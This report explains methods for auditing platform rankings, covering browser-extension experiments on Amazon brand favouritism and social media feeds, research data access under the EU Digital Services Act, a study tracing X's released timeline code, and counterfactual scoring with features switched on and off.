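Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used this method on Amazon for *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*. They recruited frequent US Amazon shoppers through Facebook ads in 2023, and 1,579 people completed enough of the study to enter the main analysis. The extension left Amazon's pages unchanged for one group and hid all Amazon brands from a second. For a third, it hid an equal number of products at random, to separate the effect of losing Amazon's brands from the effect of a shorter list. Participants picked products from six categories,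 such as batteries, socks and trash bags. One in three received a product they had picked, which gave everyone a reason to choose carefully. The personal care category contained no Amazon brands and served as a placebo.

In the unchanged group, Amazon brands made up 9.4 per cent of the products that people chose outside personal care. When the extension hid those brands, people chose products with similar prices, star ratings and delivery, but with about 9,000 fewer customer ratings on average than the unchanged group's 27,700. Farronato and colleagues report that these people did not search more or visit other shops more often over the following eight weeks.

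The experiment also separates position from merit. When the extension hid a product, everything below it moved up, so many products appeared higher than Amazon had ranked them. Farronato and colleagues included both ranks in their model of shoppers' choices. Amazon's rank reflects merit that their other variables missed, while the rank on the screen captures the position effect. By their estimates, moving a product from ninth place to fourth made people about 1.5 times as likely to choose it over a product that stayed put, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 1.2 to 1.9. An analyst who saw only Amazon's normal lists, where the two ranks are always the same, would have estimated about 2.2. An outcome test requires an estimate of this position effect, and the experiment provides one without any data from Amazon.

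Farronato and colleagues' model also partly addresses the main weakness of their 2023 panel study, which could not account for product appeal that the researchers had not recorded. In the new data, Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher among unpaid results than products with the same visible features. The gap was still about five places after they used shoppers' choices to estimate and control for hidden appeal. This makes it more likely that Amazon favours its own brands, but some of the remaining gap may still reflect merit. They could estimate hidden appeal only roughly, because about three-quarters of the products appeared in just one search. They also found no sign that Amazon personalised its results by the shopper traits they recorded, so personalisation is less likely to explain why their 2023 findings differ from those of Jürgensmeier and Skiera.

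Farronato and colleagues then calculated how different rankings would affect shoppers. Removing Amazon's brands would reduce shoppers' benefit by 5.4 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for removing the same number of random products. Moving Amazon's brands down six places would reduce it by 0.3 per cent, because some shoppers especially like them. These figures rest partly on an assumed response to prices, which the experiment did not vary. The calculation doesn't settle whether Amazon favours its own brands, because a ranking can suit shoppers and still contain an undisclosed boost. The researchers took Amazon's ranking as given, partly because they found it hard to reverse-engineer from their data. (Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the study was complete.)

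### Five alternative rankings for social media

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. Their extension took the top 30 to 50 items that each platform had sent and passed them to the researchers' own server, which returned a changed list within moments. A control group kept the platform's order, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

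- **Uprank bridging** raised posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- **Uprank bridging, downrank toxic** also lowered insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats or Republicans.
- **Diverse approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
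- **Add news** inserted articles from 95 credible news sources of varied politics.

Stray and colleagues measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on a 100-point scale. Averaged over the five alternatives, this gap shrank by 1.5 points, which they compare with a long-term American increase of about 0.6 points a year. The effect on their broader index of hostility between parties was 0.03 standard deviations. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes they had named in advance, so the result for hostility, significant only at the 5 per cent level, could be a false positive. An earlier experiment on X found a similar reduction of 2.1 points, which makes a false positive less likely.

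The results for time spent are more direct evidence of what the platforms optimise. The alternative rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, as we would expect if those platforms ranked posts to hold people's attention. On X, use rose by 0.32 minutes a day. If X were ranking purely to maximise the time these people spent on its desktop site, and doing it well, outsiders should not have been able to increase that time by re-ordering its posts. X may have been pursuing another goal, such as advertising income or use of its mobile app, or its predictions may have been poor. The results are consistent with either explanation, and they don't show whom another goal would favour.

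An extension works only in a desktop browser, while most people use social media on their phones. It also receives only what the platform has already selected, so it can't show which posts the platform dropped earlier. Even so, Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million of their reactions. Records on that scale from real people are a good standard for checking test accounts.

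### Data requests under the Digital Services Act

Researchers need data from the platform to see more than a user's screen shows, but platforms now volunteer less of it. X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platform data. It applies to services that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. By September 2026 there were about 25 of these, and Google and Bing were the only conventional search engines among them (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The European Commission had added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services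 Act*). Under Article 40(4), a researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the project and then asks the platform for the data. Article 40(3) lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works.

In late 2026 the system was running but still new to many of its intended users. Slovenia's communications regulator, for example, scheduled a session for 2 December to explain the options to researchers (Hunsky, 2026, *AKOS*). Bruns, reporting on a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, describes Article 40 as helpful but imperfect.

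Neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer aggregated, predefined datasets. Aggregates are of little use for finding a hidden objective. A table of each party's average reach per month can show that one party's posts reach more people, but not whether the system boosted them or they ranked higher on merit. Telling these apart requires data on individual posts, including their scores and the posts they competed against.

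Article 40(4) also limits requests to research on systemic risks, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. A suspected boost for a political party fits easily, but a shop's preference for its own batteries is mainly a competition matter and would be harder to present as a systemic risk.

The Commission showed that it will enforce the duty to give researchers access when it fined X in December 2025, partly for failing to do so. But a fine doesn't produce the missing data, and researchers who need records from a particular election may get them years late or never.

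Platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and reports by independent auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and have built a searchable library of them. The documents can still help outside auditors by recording specific claims they can test. For example, a platform might state that it ranks posts only by predicted interest.

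### Tracing a post back through X's code

Published code shows parts of a system that auditors cannot see in any list it produces, but it may leave out the parts that matter most. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer reported how much an auditor could learn from the code that X had released in September 2025. The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so they worked backwards from the timeline that users see. For each decision that shapes the timeline, they looked for the code responsible for it, then for the source of the data that code uses. They continued until they reached a complete explanation or something that X had not released. They also checked that the live system, as described in the release, could reach each piece of code.

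They sorted the components into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect:

| Class | What X released | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The discount for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III: interface only | The request to another service, but not how that service works | The model that predicts users' reactions |
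| IV: opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra ways of reaching users |

One example follows a paying account's reply that is shown to someone who doesn't follow the account. The reply enters a pool of about 1,700 candidate posts, and an outside service adds information, including whether the author pays. An unreleased model then predicts the chance of 15 kinds of reaction, and the system adds these up using weights that the release doesn't include. The code multiplies the resulting score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56 per cent of it. An auditor can calculate this reduction but not the original score, and X can override both factors in the live system.

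Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code on the live path depends on something missing from the release. Four concern models and scores: two ranking models, the measure of how well a post matches a user's interests, and the settings behind accounts' reputation scores. Three concern Grok, X's language model, which labels posts as spam, violent or low quality using definitions that X has not published. Another four concern sources that X maintains elsewhere, including the evergreen table and whatever assigns the gold, grey and "legacy" verification badges. The last two concern the on/off switches for several components and the values of the 30 ranking weights.

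All 30 weights default to zero, which would give every post a score of zero, so X must set other values when the system runs. Most of the weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. The code therefore shows which reactions X can reward or punish, but not which ones it does. The like and reply weights that JOPR reported come from a later release. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the newer code that X began publishing separately in January 2026.

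Several of the missing parts could contain a boost. The explicit 2023 multipliers for paying accounts no longer run, but the ranking model still receives each author's payment status and may raise or lower the score because of it. The people who fill the evergreen table could favour a political side without leaving any trace in the code. Finding no boost in this release therefore rules one out only in the parts that X published in full.

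The release could also lead an auditor to accuse X wrongly. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in old code that the 2025 feed no longer uses. Some belong to filters against "competitor" accounts and links. An auditor who searched the files for suspicious words could have reported, based on unused code, that X was suppressing its rivals in 2025.

Grok's label for a post's political leaning can be left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is for measurement only, and Bekavac and Mayer found no released filter, score adjustment or model input that uses it. When logging is on, the system counts how many posts of each leaning it shows each user. The released code thus supports X's statement that the label doesn't affect ranking, but an unreleased service could still use it.

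### Scores with the feature switched on and off

Bekavac and Mayer list what a researcher should ask X for to resolve each open question. For payment status, they suggest scores for matched posts with that feature switched on and off. This is probably the most useful request an auditor can make about any suspected boost. The platform takes a stored post, keeps every other input the same and computes the score twice:

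effect of the feature = score with the feature on − score with the feature off

Unlike an outsider, the platform can switch a product's owner by changing one entry in a copy of the data, without showing anything to users. The product's merit stays the same, so it cancels out of the difference between the scores before and after the switch.

The results also show what form the boost takes. Suppose the platform returns these scores for three posts:

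| Post | Author marked as paying | Author marked as not paying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The differences vary, but the first score is always 1.2 times the second, so the system multiplies paying authors' scores by 1.2 rather than adding a fixed bonus. The auditor can then re-rank whole lists with the feature off to calculate how much exposure the boost adds.

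The auditor should ask for the predicted reactions as well as the final score. If switching the payment feature changes the score but not the predictions, a separate rule is responsible. If the predictions change too, the model has learned to associate payment with more replies or likes, and the auditor can check whether that association is accurate. The test should also cover candidate selection and the final re-ordering, because a boost at either stage would not appear in the score.

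A difference of zero doesn't completely rule out a hidden objective. SABRE's designers favoured American's flights by favouring the connecting points those flights used, so switching the airline's name would not have changed the ranking. The auditor could switch other features that the favoured items tend to share, but a different connection also makes a flight better or worse for the traveller, so a difference in rank could reflect merit as well as favouritism.

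"Data" in Article 40 may not cover such a request, because the switched-off scores don't exist until the platform computes them. A platform that offers only predefined datasets may refuse, and a regulator might then have to order the calculation. The auditor would still need to check that the scores came from the real system. To do this, the auditor can ask the platform to recompute past feeds with every feature in its true state, then compare the resulting order with the copies that volunteers saved at the time.
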